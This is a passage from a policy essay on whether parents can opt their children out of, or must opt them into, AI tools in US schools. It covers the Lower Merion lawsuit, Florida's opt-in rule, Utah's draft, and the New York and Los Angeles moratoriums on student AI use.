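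Some religious objections to AI could qualify under Mahmoud. A chatbot that discusses sexuality or the afterlife with a seven-year-old is closer to the Maryland storybooks than a reading test is. A school can't show parents a chatbot's replies beforehand, as it can a storybook. It could only warn them that the subject might come up, and would probably have to let religious objectors avoid the chatbot altogether.

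The school board in Derby, Kansas, adopted rules on AI and a *Mahmoud* policy together. The Sentinel's *Derby schools pass AI, parental opt-out policies* (2026) describes an opt-out that families must renew every year and that covers topics conflicting with parents' religious beliefs. It would not help a Derby parent whose only worry is what happens to her son's data.

### Lev v. Lower Merion

In the Lower Merion suit, families seek a similar right on non-religious grounds. They rely on the Fourteenth Amendment, which the Supreme Court has interpreted since the 1920s as protecting parents' right to direct their children's upbringing and education. Their lawyer, Andrew Liddell of the EdTech Law Center, which has also sued IXL and PowerSchool, believes the case is the first of its kind.

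Parents whose objections aren't religious have some recent encouragement. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, in March 2026, the Supreme Court reinstated a ruling that California parents have a right to know when their child socially transitions at school. Some of the parents in that case had relied on the Fourteenth Amendment alone. But *Mirabelli* supports a right to notice more strongly than a right to alternative instruction, because notifying a parent is much less work for a school than teaching her child differently.

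Courts have generally rejected parents' challenges to teaching materials, so the families insist that they are challenging the school's methods, not its curriculum. The two are hard to separate. If a math program runs on a Chromebook and chooses each child's next problem, refusing the Chromebook also means refusing part of the math course.

The outcome depends largely on which legal test the judge applies. Liddell argues that the district must show a compelling interest, and asks what interest it has in children being off task all day. If the judge doesn't think the policy burdens a fundamental right, the district needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and few school policies fail that test. David Rubin, whose firm represents 115 school districts in New Jersey, told Walsh that he didn't think the parents' theory was very likely to succeed. Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor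 who would like the parents to win, thought their claim went a step or two beyond anything the Court has recognized.

The parents will probably lose on the constitutional point. Their best argument may be a practical one, that the district has already done what it now calls impossible. A similar argument hurt the Maryland board. But letting one kindergartner work by hand is weak evidence that the district could do the same for hundreds of older pupils.

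Letting parents opt out has more political support than legal support. Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, said in August that parents should be able to ask for an alternative if a technology tool, particularly one using AI, is wrong for their child (Jacobson (2026), in *Parents demanding tech opt outs take their fight to Federal Court*), but her remark did not give them a right to one.

### When one child in the class opts out

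Suppose Nora's class uses the AI tutor for twenty minutes a day and her father says no. He can say he knows his daughter and deals with the consequences at home. Adam Washington, a Lower Merion father, described fighting with his 15-year-old at night over the school laptop. Another parent, Carrie Palmisano, told the board that if screen time was as minimal as the district claimed, opting out should be easy.

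Palmisano's argument is good, but it works only if the tool is marginal. Twenty minutes a day over a 180-day school year is 60 hours, and a teacher has to find other work for Nora in all of them. An assessment is far easier to replace. If a teacher-run reading test takes ten minutes, testing three children takes half an hour, and testing a class of 25 takes a little over four hours. On this measure, the parents in Albuquerque have a stronger case than those in Lower Merion.

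Opting out of school software also differs from the problem Sotomayor described, in which schools have the endless task of predicting which stories might offend some family. A district can easily list the software it uses. Its harder task is providing an alternative for students who opt out.

Even that work is smaller than it looks, because the teacher does most of it for the first objector. Nine other children can use the same workbook as Nora. Lower Merion had recently voted to buy a math program that comes with physical books as well as software, so some of the alternative already existed. At Lev's elementary school, about 20 third-grade families expressed interest in opting out, enough to fill a class. Ranelli's room of 20 or 30 children would then be an ordinary classroom with a teacher the school already employs.

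The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion is considering screen time limits in schools* (2026) reports that Sarah Eckert, an education professor, thought this route risked a segregated system. It also reports that Seth Ruderman, a parent who agreed that children spent too much time on screens, asked whether five objectors in a grade would need their own teacher. A separate class would still have to join the others for some things, since Pennsylvania requires schools to give its standardized tests online from third grade.

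Keeping Nora in the same room avoids segregating her but makes her conspicuous. Lev's kindergartner said he felt lucky not to have an iPad, but a twelve-year-old who is the only one with a workbook may feel differently, at the age when children care most about their peers. The simplest remedy is to let any pupil choose the workbook on any day. Then Nora doesn't stand out because of her father's objection, and a classmate who concentrates badly on a screen can use the workbook too. WHYY's *Some Lower Merion parents don’t want their kids to use tech* describes one such pupil, a high school student named Aliyah, who watched Netflix in class with her earbuds hidden under her hair. When her grades fell, her mother asked the school to take the laptop away, and the school said it couldn't.

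Classmates' use of the tool also still affects a child who opts out. If the other children are absorbed in their screens, Nora has fewer people to work with, and a class discussion will draw on answers the tutor gave them. Where a program records children reading aloud, a microphone might pick up a child whose parents refused. Enough objections could also lead a district to cut back tools that other families value. One Lower Merion parent worried that her children would lose accelerated math on their Chromebooks.

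Only a common rule can deal with these shared effects. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who serves on a local education council, told Jacobson most parents would rather have strict screen-time policies than opt out one by one. Ruderman went further and said opt-outs help a district avoid "the hard work" of fixing its programs.

Some evidence supports his view. The parents who fought hardest in Lower Merion included several doctors and professors, and their group hired a public relations firm. Such families are the most likely to use an opt-out, and if they had quietly received one, they might have stopped complaining. Because the district refused, they kept going, and the youngest children in every family lost their devices. Something similar happened in New Mexico, where The Maybe's *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma* credits one Santa Fe parent, a former Pinterest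 whistleblower, with getting fifteen districts to drop Amira in six weeks. When Albuquerque's parents complained, the company deleted every child's old recordings, including those of children whose parents had never heard of the petition.

Still, it would be wrong to deny a family an opt-out so that it keeps pressing for changes that help others. The law professor Peter Ormerod told the Lower Merion board not to take away the seat belt before building the airbag, meaning that it should keep the opt-out until other protections are in place. He has the better argument, at least while a district cannot show that a tool works or that its limits are effective. A district can improve a program and excuse a few children from it in the meantime.

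A fair opt-out should also not depend on being well connected. Parents who work nights can't attend board meetings, and immigrant families may hesitate to put an objection in writing. One Albuquerque city councilor worried that voice recordings could expose immigrant families. The district can make opting out fairer by letting parents refuse with one reply and by setting a safe default for children whose parents never respond.

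### What makes an opt-out real

A real opt-out requires notice before the first use, because parents can't refuse something they don't know about. San Francisco also uses Amira, to screen young children for reading difficulties. According to the school district's page *K-2 Reading Difficulties Risk Screener*, parents hear about the screening at least 15 days before it begins, in a letter that explains how to opt out. DeRadke, by contrast, found out after a year of recordings. The notice should name the tool and state that it uses AI and what it records.

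Parents need an opt-out form they can understand and use. Albuquerque's form failed at this, since a mother trying to refuse an AI test could have read it and concluded that it was about something else. Refusing should take a few minutes on a phone, in the family's own language, and shouldn't require a reason. A school that demands a reason will end up deciding which objections are respectable. Requiring yearly renewal, as in Derby, is a heavier burden on refusal than it seems, because a parent who has already refused is treated as consenting if she forgets the form.

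The alternative should serve the same purpose as the tool but needn't be identical, and the school should have it ready before anyone asks. Shafer's standard of an equivalent experience would rule out almost any opt-out if it meant the same activities in the same format, but a child can also learn fractions from a book. DIBELS is a reasonable substitute for Amira's screening because teachers can also use it to identify struggling children. Florida's rule includes an alternative, so teachers don't have to improvise one.

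Children should also not be penalized for opting out, whether through lower grades, less access to advanced work or a lecture about falling behind. Lower Merion's rule on homework in seventh and eighth grade protects students in this way, which makes its general refusal to allow opt-outs harder to understand. Lev alleges that the superintendent told him parents who objected were welcome to leave for private schools, which would have meant paying tuition.

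Finally, the school should delete the data it already holds and make the company do the same, as Albuquerque eventually did. Districts in New Mexico can also choose the simpler option of not saving recordings. Deleting data doesn't undo training already done on it, so parents need to be able to refuse to let their child's data be used for training before the child puts on the headset.

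## Florida's rule that parents must opt in

By July 2027, every public school district in Florida must have a policy that lets pupils use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, only if a parent has agreed. In Lower Merion and Albuquerque, parents had to ask their schools to leave a child out. Florida's legislature considered the opt-in requirement in the spring but did not enact even a weaker version. Six months later the State Board of Education, whose members the governor appoints, adopted the requirement as an administrative rule.

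### Two senators and the parents who don't answer

Senate Bill 482, which the Republican senator Tom Leek filed in December 2025, was mainly about companion chatbots. The Miami Herald's *DeSantis’ push for ‘AI Bill of Rights’ reaches Florida’s K-12 schools* (2026) reports that a committee added provisions on schools in February. Before giving a pupil a login for an AI tool, a school would have to tell the parents what the tool was for and let them opt out.

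Erin Grall, another Republican, thought this was too weak. Her amendment replaced the opt-out with an opt-in and banned the tools before sixth grade (Florida Senate, 2026). She feared that busy parents would overlook an opt-out notice, according to *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* (Russon, 2026).

Leek answered with a substitute amendment (Florida Senate, 2026). It kept the opt-out and turned the ban into a restriction with three exceptions: use directed and supervised by school staff, translation for pupils learning English, and support for pupils with disabilities. Leek said pupils in the last two groups were the ones already using AI in schools, and he feared an opt-in would cut them off if their parents weren't paying attention.

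Both senators worried about parents who don't respond. If nobody read the notice, Grall was concerned that a child would get a risky tool, and Leek that a child would lose a useful one. In terms of the error calculation for school consent forms, they disagreed about which mistake does more harm. Both could have been right, but about different children. Losing a translation tool can leave an English learner unable to follow the lesson, while losing a general chatbot usually does a ten-year-old very little harm. An opt-in rule that exempted Leek's two groups would have addressed most of both senators' concerns.

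The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that the Senate adopted Leek's version on March 4 and passed the bill by 35 votes to 2. Grall voted against it. The House never voted on it, because its speaker, Daniel Perez, wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and the bill died on March 13. The Senate passed a refiled version by 37 votes to 1 in a special session in April. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that Grall cast the only vote against it and called its opt-out "permissive". The House ignored that bill as well.

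### How the summer draft changed

The Florida Department of Education then wrote its own version as an amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, which governs schools' internet safety policies. The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026) describes the July draft, which already let parents opt their children in. The final text differs from the draft in several ways.

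The draft gave districts until January 1, 2027, in the middle of a school year, and the final text gives them until July 1.

Under the draft, parents who opted in could also limit how long their child used a tool. The final text has no such option, so a mother who would accept twenty minutes a day but not two hours must either consent without a limit or refuse. Individual limits would have been awkward to run, since a teacher might have had to track 25 of them. But a district could have offered two or three standard limits, and screen time was among the main complaints in Lower Merion.

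Under the draft, parents would receive information about alternatives without AI. The final text also requires those alternatives to be "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access".

The definition of the tools also narrowed. The Senate bill covered any instructional software that "uses artificial intelligence, including machine learning". The final rule covers only software that uses generative AI, but it keeps the phrase "including machine learning", which makes its scope less clear because machine learning is the broader category.

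| | Grall's amendment | Leek's substitute, which the Senate passed | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a parent doesn't reply | Child is left out | Child is included | Child is left out |
| Before sixth grade | Banned | Allowed with supervision, or for English learners and disabled pupils | Allowed after an extra review |
| AI covered | Any AI that pupils use to learn | Any AI that pupils use to learn | Generative AI that pupils use to learn |
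| What a child left out gets | A comparable activity, without penalty | A comparable activity, without penalty | A comparable tool, with no mention of penalties |
| Schools covered | Public and private | Public and private | District and charter |

Grall lost the vote in March, but the rule adopted her default that parents must opt in. It omitted her ban for younger children and, unlike her proposal, does not cover private schools.

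### What the rule requires

The board approved the rule on September 16, 2026. The wording discussed here comes from the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, the text sent to the board for that vote. News reports of the approved rule match that text on the opt-in, the alternative and the ban on companions. An earlier CBS News report, *Florida moves to regulate AI in public colleges and K-12 schools*, could mislead parents because it described the August proposal as letting them opt their child out, which is the opposite default.

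The rule works through the districts, by listing what each one's internet safety policy must contain. When a district or charter school approves an AI tool for lessons, it must notify parents in plain, non-technical language. The notice has to include:

- the name of the application or platform
- the grades and subjects that will use it
- how pupils will interact with it, including whether it gives automated feedback
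- how to object to its content
- if pupils will use it directly, the option to opt in and information about the alternative

Nora's father would learn more from this notice than from most school technology forms, but he wouldn't learn what happens to her conversations or how often the tutor is wrong. A separate state rule on online services has its own notices, so he may get some of this information in another document. Companies must tell the district about known limitations and any independent studies of the tool, but the notice to parents doesn't have to include either. A district can approve a tool that nobody has independently evaluated.

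The opt-in requirement appears only in the list of what the notice must include, and no sentence directly forbids a school from giving the tool to a child whose parents haven't replied. That prohibition follows from the duty to provide an alternative for children whose parents "do not opt them in". Few districts will risk reading the rule any other way. But it leaves open whether a parent must agree in writing, how long consent lasts and how to withdraw it. A model policy from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' rights group, is clearer, requiring written consent that parents can revoke at any time.

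The rule also doesn't address changes to a tool that parents have already accepted. After a change like the one Google made to Classroom in August 2026, a district could ask parents again or rely on their earlier consent.

Florida requires AI tools to keep records of pupils' conversations for at least 30 days so that parents can see them. The district may also read them to check whether the tutor is accurate and suits the pupil's age. Albuquerque, by contrast, promised to delete recordings from its reading program within 48 hours. Parents can't discover that a chatbot gave bad advice if the conversation has been deleted, but a stored conversation can leak, and Florida sets no maximum storage period. A stored conversation can also get a child into trouble at home, because parents may read what she told the tutor about them, and schools don't have to warn her of that.

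The rule settles two matters for everyone, so parents have no say in them. The first is training. Tools may not "sell, monetize, profile, or commercially exploit student data to train commercial AI models". The wording is ambiguous. A company could argue that it bans selling data only when the buyer wants to train a model, though other state privacy rules would probably stop the sale anyway. A flat ban protects children better than an opt-in here, because a child's words are hard to remove from a trained model.

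The other is companionship. Districts may not deploy AI "designed, marketed, or configured" to meet a pupil's social or emotional needs, to simulate friendship, or to use human-like features to keep a pupil interacting. A mother who thinks a friendly chatbot would help her lonely son can't opt him in at school. American rules on medical research similarly limit what parents can consent to, but they provide for exceptional cases. Florida's ban would keep out even a wellbeing chatbot backed by good evidence.

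The ban depends on a system's purpose, so it may not cover a general chatbot. Gemini probably complies because Google offers it to schools for learning, even though Common Sense Media's testers could draw it into conversations about self-harm and administrators can't switch those off. The ban will keep out products advertised as friends, but it will do little about pupils who confide in an AI math tutor.

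### A fifth-grader whose form never comes back

Leo is ten, and his school district wants to use an AI tutor for fractions. Because he is in fifth grade, the district must first do an extra review to check that the tutor suits his age and matches the state's academic standards. It then adds the tutor to a public list of approved tools and sends parents the notice.

Leo's mother doesn't see the notice. The district doesn't have to remind her, phone her or translate it if she doesn't read English. Leo can't log in with the other children, and he must be given the alternative. If his school is like many of those that have sent out opt-in forms for research, a good part of his class could be in the same position.

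The hardest part of the rule is deciding what counts as a substantively comparable alternative. In *Parents will have to approve AI usage in Florida schools* (Stein, 2026), Maya Israel, a University of Florida professor who helped write the guidelines, says that AI offers a kind of personalization that paper and pencil can't match one for one. If she is right about Leo's AI tutor, a workbook isn't comparable, and the district owes him something closer to a human tutor. If a workbook is comparable, the district will struggle to explain why it bought the AI tutor. The better a company's product is, the more a district has to spend on a comparable alternative for a child who doesn't use it.

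The alternative must be a "non-artificial intelligence instructional tool", which can be read in two ways. It could mean a tool with no AI at all. The rule defines AI broadly enough to include older math programs that predict which problem a pupil should try next, so those programs couldn't serve as the alternative. Or it could mean any tool outside the rule's category of "artificial intelligence instructional tool", which is limited to generative AI. A pupil whose parents refuse AI could then use one of the older math programs, which may well be comparable to the generative AI tool. The second reading is more practical and may be cheaper for districts, but those parents may be surprised to find that their child is still using AI.

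Both versions of the Senate bill required that the alternative be "without penalty", but the rule doesn't. Its requirement of comparable quality should rule out the crudest penalties, such as a zero for the assignment, but whether it protects Leo from finishing later than his classmates or missing an advanced unit available only through the tutor is less clear.

Leo has no say in the decision. Even if he badly wants to try the tutor and shows his teacher that he understands it well, he still has to wait for a parent's signature.

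### A pupil whom AI assesses

Tessa is in eighth grade. Her district runs a program that uses grades, attendance and disciplinary records to predict which pupils will fail algebra. The program places her in a remedial class without her ever logging in to anything.

The rule's definition of an AI instructional tool excludes systems that "do not interact with students" and systems that analyze, classify, predict or detect things from existing data. When a district uses an excluded system to make a prediction about a student, the rule doesn't require it to notify her parents or get their opt-in. The program doesn't appear on the public list, and the district doesn't have to report it to the state. Other laws on school records still apply, but a parent has to know that a prediction exists before asking to see it.

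The rule also forbids undisclosed behavior monitoring, social scoring and psychological profiling. But that clause applies only to AI instructional tools, so it doesn't cover the software most likely to do these things, which monitors or sorts pupils without talking to them.

There are reasons for the exclusion. Schools have used statistical predictions for years, and a district could hardly run a warning system for failing pupils if it covered only families who had signed up, since it would probably miss the children who need help most. But those reasons don't justify secrecy. The district could tell Tessa's parents that software influenced the placement and let them ask a person to review it.

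The exclusion also fits badly with the argument that inspired the opt-in. Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) quotes Grall warning in the Senate about tools that produce "a profile, prediction, monitoring". Her amendment covered only tools that pupils use, so it wouldn't have helped Tessa either. But it would have covered predictive software that pupils log in to, and the rule may not. If New Mexico's education department is right that the Amira reading program doesn't generate content, a Florida school could probably have children read aloud to it without an opt-in.

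The rule also leaves out children at private schools, because it binds only district and charter school boards. The law firm Rumberger Kirk's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* notes that the Senate bill would have covered private schools and private providers of the state's free pre-kindergarten.

The definition may cover more than districts expect. Google Search now includes generated answers, so a district that provides it for schoolwork is arguably providing a generative AI tool. Florida schools may therefore need each family's permission before a child can use Google Search.

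### Utah: notice and state limits

By contrast, the Utah State Board of Education's *Classroom Technology and Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a draft rule from June, would require a school or teacher who uses generative AI in lessons to notify parents in writing. Parents would also get a list of the digital tools in their child's classroom and could ask for the child's browsing history. But for ordinary lessons, the draft would not require parents' consent or give them a right to refuse generative AI.

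The state itself would bar pupils from using generative AI for academic work unless a teacher authorized it for a specific purpose. It would also allow almost no classroom screen time from kindergarten through third grade, and no internet-dependent homework through sixth grade.

Utah requires opt-in for only a few decisions and varies it by age. A middle school pupil could take a school device home only with a parent's written consent, while a high school pupil could do so unless a parent objected. Older pupils could take special courses for experimenting with AI, but only voluntarily and with written consent. Utah uses defaults more carefully than Florida, which applies a single rule to every generative tool and every grade.

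If Leo lived in Utah, he would use the tutor with his class, under a teacher's supervision, even though his mother missed the email, and his homework would be on paper. The draft would also do somewhat more for Tessa, though her parents still couldn't opt her out. Its inventory of approved tools includes those that only educators use, its ban on psychological profiling also covers tools that pupils don't log in to, and teachers couldn't leave grading entirely to generative AI.

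The Utah draft gives little help to a family with a good reason to object. A father can read in the notice that his daughter will use a chatbot on Tuesday, but the draft doesn't oblige the school to act on his reply. Florida's rule protects that father well, but it protects a child whose parents never read what the school sends only by keeping generative tools away from him, whether they are good or bad.

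### The case for and against the opt-in

Henry Mack, Florida's education commissioner, defends the rule as a way for parents to make "an affirmative decision". The rule's text also refers to parents' "primary right" to direct their children's upbringing and education. This is a good reason to let parents refuse, but Leek's opt-out would have done that too. Grall makes the stronger argument for opt-in, that a right to refuse does little for parents who miss the notice. The option can be easy to miss. The school district in Orange County, which includes Orlando, told Stein that parents could take a child out of an AI lesson by contacting the teacher, but its written AI policy doesn't mention this.

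To get consent from most families under the opt-in, a district also has to describe the tool persuasively, because parents are under no obligation to reply. Under an opt-out, a district loses no participants by sending a vague notice.

The main practical objection is that the rule creates extra work. The department expects a notice for each approved tool, so a district that adopts one in October has to write to families again. Recording the answers shouldn't be too difficult. Sarasota County told FOX 13's *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines* that it would track them in the system it already uses for other permissions. Teaching the class is much harder, because a teacher may have 14 children using an AI tutor and 11 without it. Florida's largest teachers' union supports rules that protect children, but its president, Andrew Spar, said in Waagmeester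 (2026), *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD*, that teachers shouldn't get extra work without extra support. The rule requires training for teachers but provides no staff or money for teaching a separate lesson to the children without the tutor.

A district can avoid most of this work by choosing tools that the opt-in doesn't cover. The teacher could put the chatbot on the classroom screen and type the pupils' questions herself, since the pupils wouldn't be using it directly. The district could also buy older adaptive software or limit AI to staff. Some of these choices would be improvements. But a district might drop a good AI tutor because half the class can't use it. Pupils whose parents said yes would then lose the tutor because other parents didn't respond.

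The rule does not address Leek's worry about unequal access. It does not exempt English learners or pupils with disabilities, though the Senate had exempted both groups. A boy who has just arrived from Haiti may need a parent's agreement to use a translation tool, and the request may come in English. Pupils with disabilities may be better placed, because their parents usually help write an individual education plan, and the school could ask for permission then. Poorer districts may also run the consent process badly. Stein cites research by the nonprofit Bellwether, which found that rural schools and schools with many low-income pupils were less likely to have any AI policy.

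Nobody can yet measure how many children will lose access, since the rule doesn't apply until the 2027–28 school year. Even then the state may not find out, because districts must report which tools they use, how often and for how long, but not how many parents opted in, refused or never replied. Reporting those three numbers would take almost no extra work and would show whether access reflects parents' decisions or mostly depends on whether they read the school's emails.

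The rule's most serious omission is the child's assent. A pupil's refusal has no effect, so Nora could find the tutor creepy and still have to use it because her father clicked yes in August. The Senate's amendments referred to the parent of a *minor* student, but the rule drops the word "minor". Read literally, it would require an eighteen-year-old in her last year of high school to get a parent's permission to use a tutor she could open on her own phone.

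Districts can fix some of this themselves, because the rule sets only minimum requirements for their policies. After a parent says yes, the teacher can ask the pupil too, and offer a child who says no the alternative that the school must have ready anyway. If a pupil like Leo is interested but his mother hasn't replied, the school could phone her.

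## New York and Los Angeles: a pause in place of individual consent

On September 2, 2026, the country's two largest school districts restricted generative AI for pupils instead of asking each parent for consent. New York City paused it for its younger pupils, and Los Angeles blocked it for all pupils. In both cities, parents who want their ten-year-old to use an AI tutor in class have no way to opt in. Two weeks after these decisions, Florida's board approved a rule that will require districts to ask every parent before a pupil uses generative AI.

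### New York

New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI in classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the school system's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also barred companion chatbots in every grade.

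High schools can apply to use one of five approved tools, in at most five classes per school and for no more than 50,000 students across the city. Students may spend at most 15 minutes a week on Quill, a reading and writing program, and one class period a week on a project course from Intel. Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and what can go wrong with it.

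New York City Public Schools' written rules let teachers use AI to plan lessons but not to grade pupils or decide who moves up a grade. Pupils with disabilities keep any tool in their individual education plans, and English learners keep the tools they need to follow lessons. Senator Leek feared that an opt-in would cut off these two groups in Florida.

New York City blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but dropped that approach by May. In March 2026 it published a draft policy that sorted AI uses into green, yellow and red, and left most decisions about pupils' use to individual teachers. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that parents protested and that Samuels admitted the draft had "missed the mark". The new mayor chose a one-year pause, half as long as Haimson had requested in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative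 AI*. Mamdani said that a year would give the city time to judge the results, and that it could then extend or amend the policy.

### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium without the school board's knowledge and told board members at the first meeting of the board's AI committee. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that the administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Nick Melvoin, another member, didn't object to the block but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

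The district had tried individual consent in its 2024 guidelines, which told teachers to get parents' consent for specific apps, according to *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By last year, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools once they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's responsible use policy, K-12 Dive reports.

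Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that the pause affects 378,000 pupils. Filtering software blocks every site or app it classes as an AI tool, both on the district's laptops and tablets and on pupils' own devices when they are signed in to a school account. The district has no rule against pupils using AI at home without signing in. Teachers can still use AI. The committee is due to recommend a lasting policy by the end of the school year.

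### The case for deciding once

Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen, saying that a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove but a sixteen-year-old can learn. The comparison supports an age limit but doesn't explain why the city should set it, since parents usually decide when a child may use the stove.

The safety of an AI tutor can be compared to that of a school bus or a medicine. State inspectors check a bus's brakes, and a regulator reviews a drug before any doctor can prescribe it. Parents aren't asked to approve the brakes, because most couldn't judge them and their signatures wouldn't make the bus safer. On this view, whether an AI tutor gives dangerous advice or leaks conversations is the same sort of question, and a district that asks each parent to answer it is passing its own job to people with less time and information.

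If the parents of New York's 600,000 younger pupils each spent 20 minutes reading about a single tool, the reading would take 200,000 hours in total, or about a hundred years of full-time work. A small team could review the tool far more thoroughly in a few weeks.

When one rule covers every pupil, teachers don't have to prepare a second lesson and no child has to work alone from a workbook. A common rule also protects pupils who don't want to use AI. In Florida, a pupil's refusal has no effect once a parent agrees, but in New York, a seventh grader who doesn't want to use AI doesn't have to persuade anyone.

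Vetting settles whether a school may offer a tool, but not whether a particular child must use it. Parents can usually refuse a licensed medicine for their child, and they can drive her to school if they distrust the bus. New York City promises to notify families whose children take part in its high school pilots, but its guidance doesn't mention a way to decline. Kelly Clancy, the Brooklyn mother who wanted strict common rules on screen time, objected that the pilots would make teenagers "guinea pigs for big tech".

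Houston uses both approaches. Its guidebook lets pupils under 14 use approved tools in class with a staff member supervising, while older pupils need a parent's consent and their teacher's permission. Asking parents only about the older pupils makes sense if they use the tools with less supervision.

### How much vetting there is

The argument for deciding once depends on someone checking the tools, and New York so far does only part of that checking. Its review covers data privacy and security, so for now a tool could pass and still teach badly. The city says it is committed to building the capacity to assess bias and whether a tool helps pupils learn.

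Officials also said they were disabling the AI features of 38 programs that schools already used, because those features didn't meet the new standards. That supports the new standards but casts doubt on the old ones. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that the city didn't name the 38 programs, and that officials had admitted having little hard data on how much schools were using AI. Parents who want to know whether their child was using one of the programs would have to ask the school.

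The city's list includes Amira, the reading tutor that Albuquerque kept using after parents complained. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), city councilman Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. The city will switch off Amira's AI. New Mexico's education department defends the program, saying it is not a chatbot and does not generate content. The same product is therefore acceptable for a first grader in Albuquerque but not for one in Brooklyn. A drug regulator makes one decision for a whole country, but the United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, and few have a staff like New York's.

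The burden of vetting a tool could therefore move from parents to districts that can't do it either. After an incident involving AI images in a Los Angeles school, LAist reported critics' view that districts, schools and parents often lack the time or resources to ensure software doesn't produce harmful material. A state or a group of districts could share the work, and small districts could adopt their decisions.

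A district also needs evidence to vet an AI product. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from company-sponsored research. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalized tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. These findings are compatible because a tutor that asks a pupil to explain her reasoning is a different product from one that writes her essay, but New York's pause treats the two alike.

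The pause won't produce much evidence about the children it covers. All five pilots are in high schools, and the advisory group that will study them is due to report in April 2027, before the school year ends. The group could learn whether ninth graders benefit from 20 minutes a week of AI math coaching, but it would get no direct evidence about fourth graders. The city could get that evidence by running a small study in a few elementary schools, with parents' permission and the children's assent, and stopping it if the results were bad.

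### Willing parents and children without AI at home

A ban overrides parents who have thought about the matter and want their child to use AI at school. It also overrides pupils, including a sixteen-year-old in Los Angeles who had completed the required lesson last year and lost access along with the kindergartners. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, supports a pause but would prefer that schools or communities set the policy, because views within a large district differ so much. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports Jones's hope that the pauses will produce ideas for building safe products, which she thinks schools are "not even close" to having.

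Both cities control only what schools provide, so a willing parent can still let her child use a chatbot at home. But some families can do this more easily than others. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise and has led schools in Chicago and Rochester, argues that middle-class children will learn to use AI at home while "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer" (Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*).

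*Agency in the Algorithm* (Harding, Croft and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit Bellwether, cites figures showing that AI use among high-income teenagers was 24 percentage points higher than among low-income teenagers in 2025, twice the previous year's gap. The gap doubled while most districts allowed AI, so letting schools use it evidently isn't enough to close the gap. By the fall of 2024, 67% of richer districts had trained their teachers in generative AI, against 39% of poorer ones. Harding and colleagues warn that poorer schools could end up with "too much of the wrong kind of AI", meaning cheap automated tools in place of teachers, which a pause also prevents.

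Brizard's objection is therefore weak for seven-year-olds, who have years to catch up, and strong for pupils about to leave school. New York partly answers it by teaching all its high school students about AI, while Los Angeles applies its block to high school students in full.

Some people doubt that a district can enforce a ban. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI is "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software, including presentation tools and predictive text. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but pupils can still read them. Under Google's November plan, the only official way to remove the summaries will be to stop using Google Search. Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere. She is right that an imperfect ban can still keep a chatbot out of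 a second-grade reading lesson. But Lee also expects odd cases that the rules didn't foresee, and teachers or principals will have to settle those, so some decisions will again be made locally.

### Four model policies

Other districts can copy policies that campaigners have already written, some of which call for longer pauses. By the end of August, half the candidates for Chicago's school board had pledged to seek a three-year moratorium. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) proposes five years, so a child in fourth grade when a district adopted it would be in ninth grade when it expired. None of the periods campaigners have proposed, whether two, three or five years, corresponds to a known date by which research will have settled anything.

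Under Fairplay's policy, the district decides for all pupils, whatever their parents say. Within three months, it must stop using generative AI products with pupils and switch off generative features in other software, dropping any product where that isn't possible. There are two exceptions. One covers legally required accommodations, such as tools in a disabled pupil's education plan, or a tool that a healthcare provider says in writing is necessary to treat a pupil's condition. The other lets an administrator exempt a tool that is "strictly necessary" for a defined curriculum objective, meaning that pupils can't meet the objective without it. A chatbot might qualify for a lesson on how to question its answers, but an AI fractions tutor could never qualify, even if excellent research showed that it worked better than a textbook, because children can learn fractions without it.

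The policy expires after five years. If the school board does nothing, the ban ends and no rule replaces it. Nora's district could then accept a company's default settings as if there had been no ban.

Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, which the legal nonprofit wrote with Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute, is meant to prevent this. The district vets each AI tool for pupils and requires independent evidence that it is safe, protects privacy and works. A tool stays out if the district does nothing, so the company has to produce the evidence, as it would in medicine. This can become circular, because a company can't easily show that a tool works in schools if no school may use it. The policy's overview asks parents and pupils to campaign for these standards and doesn't mention individual consent.

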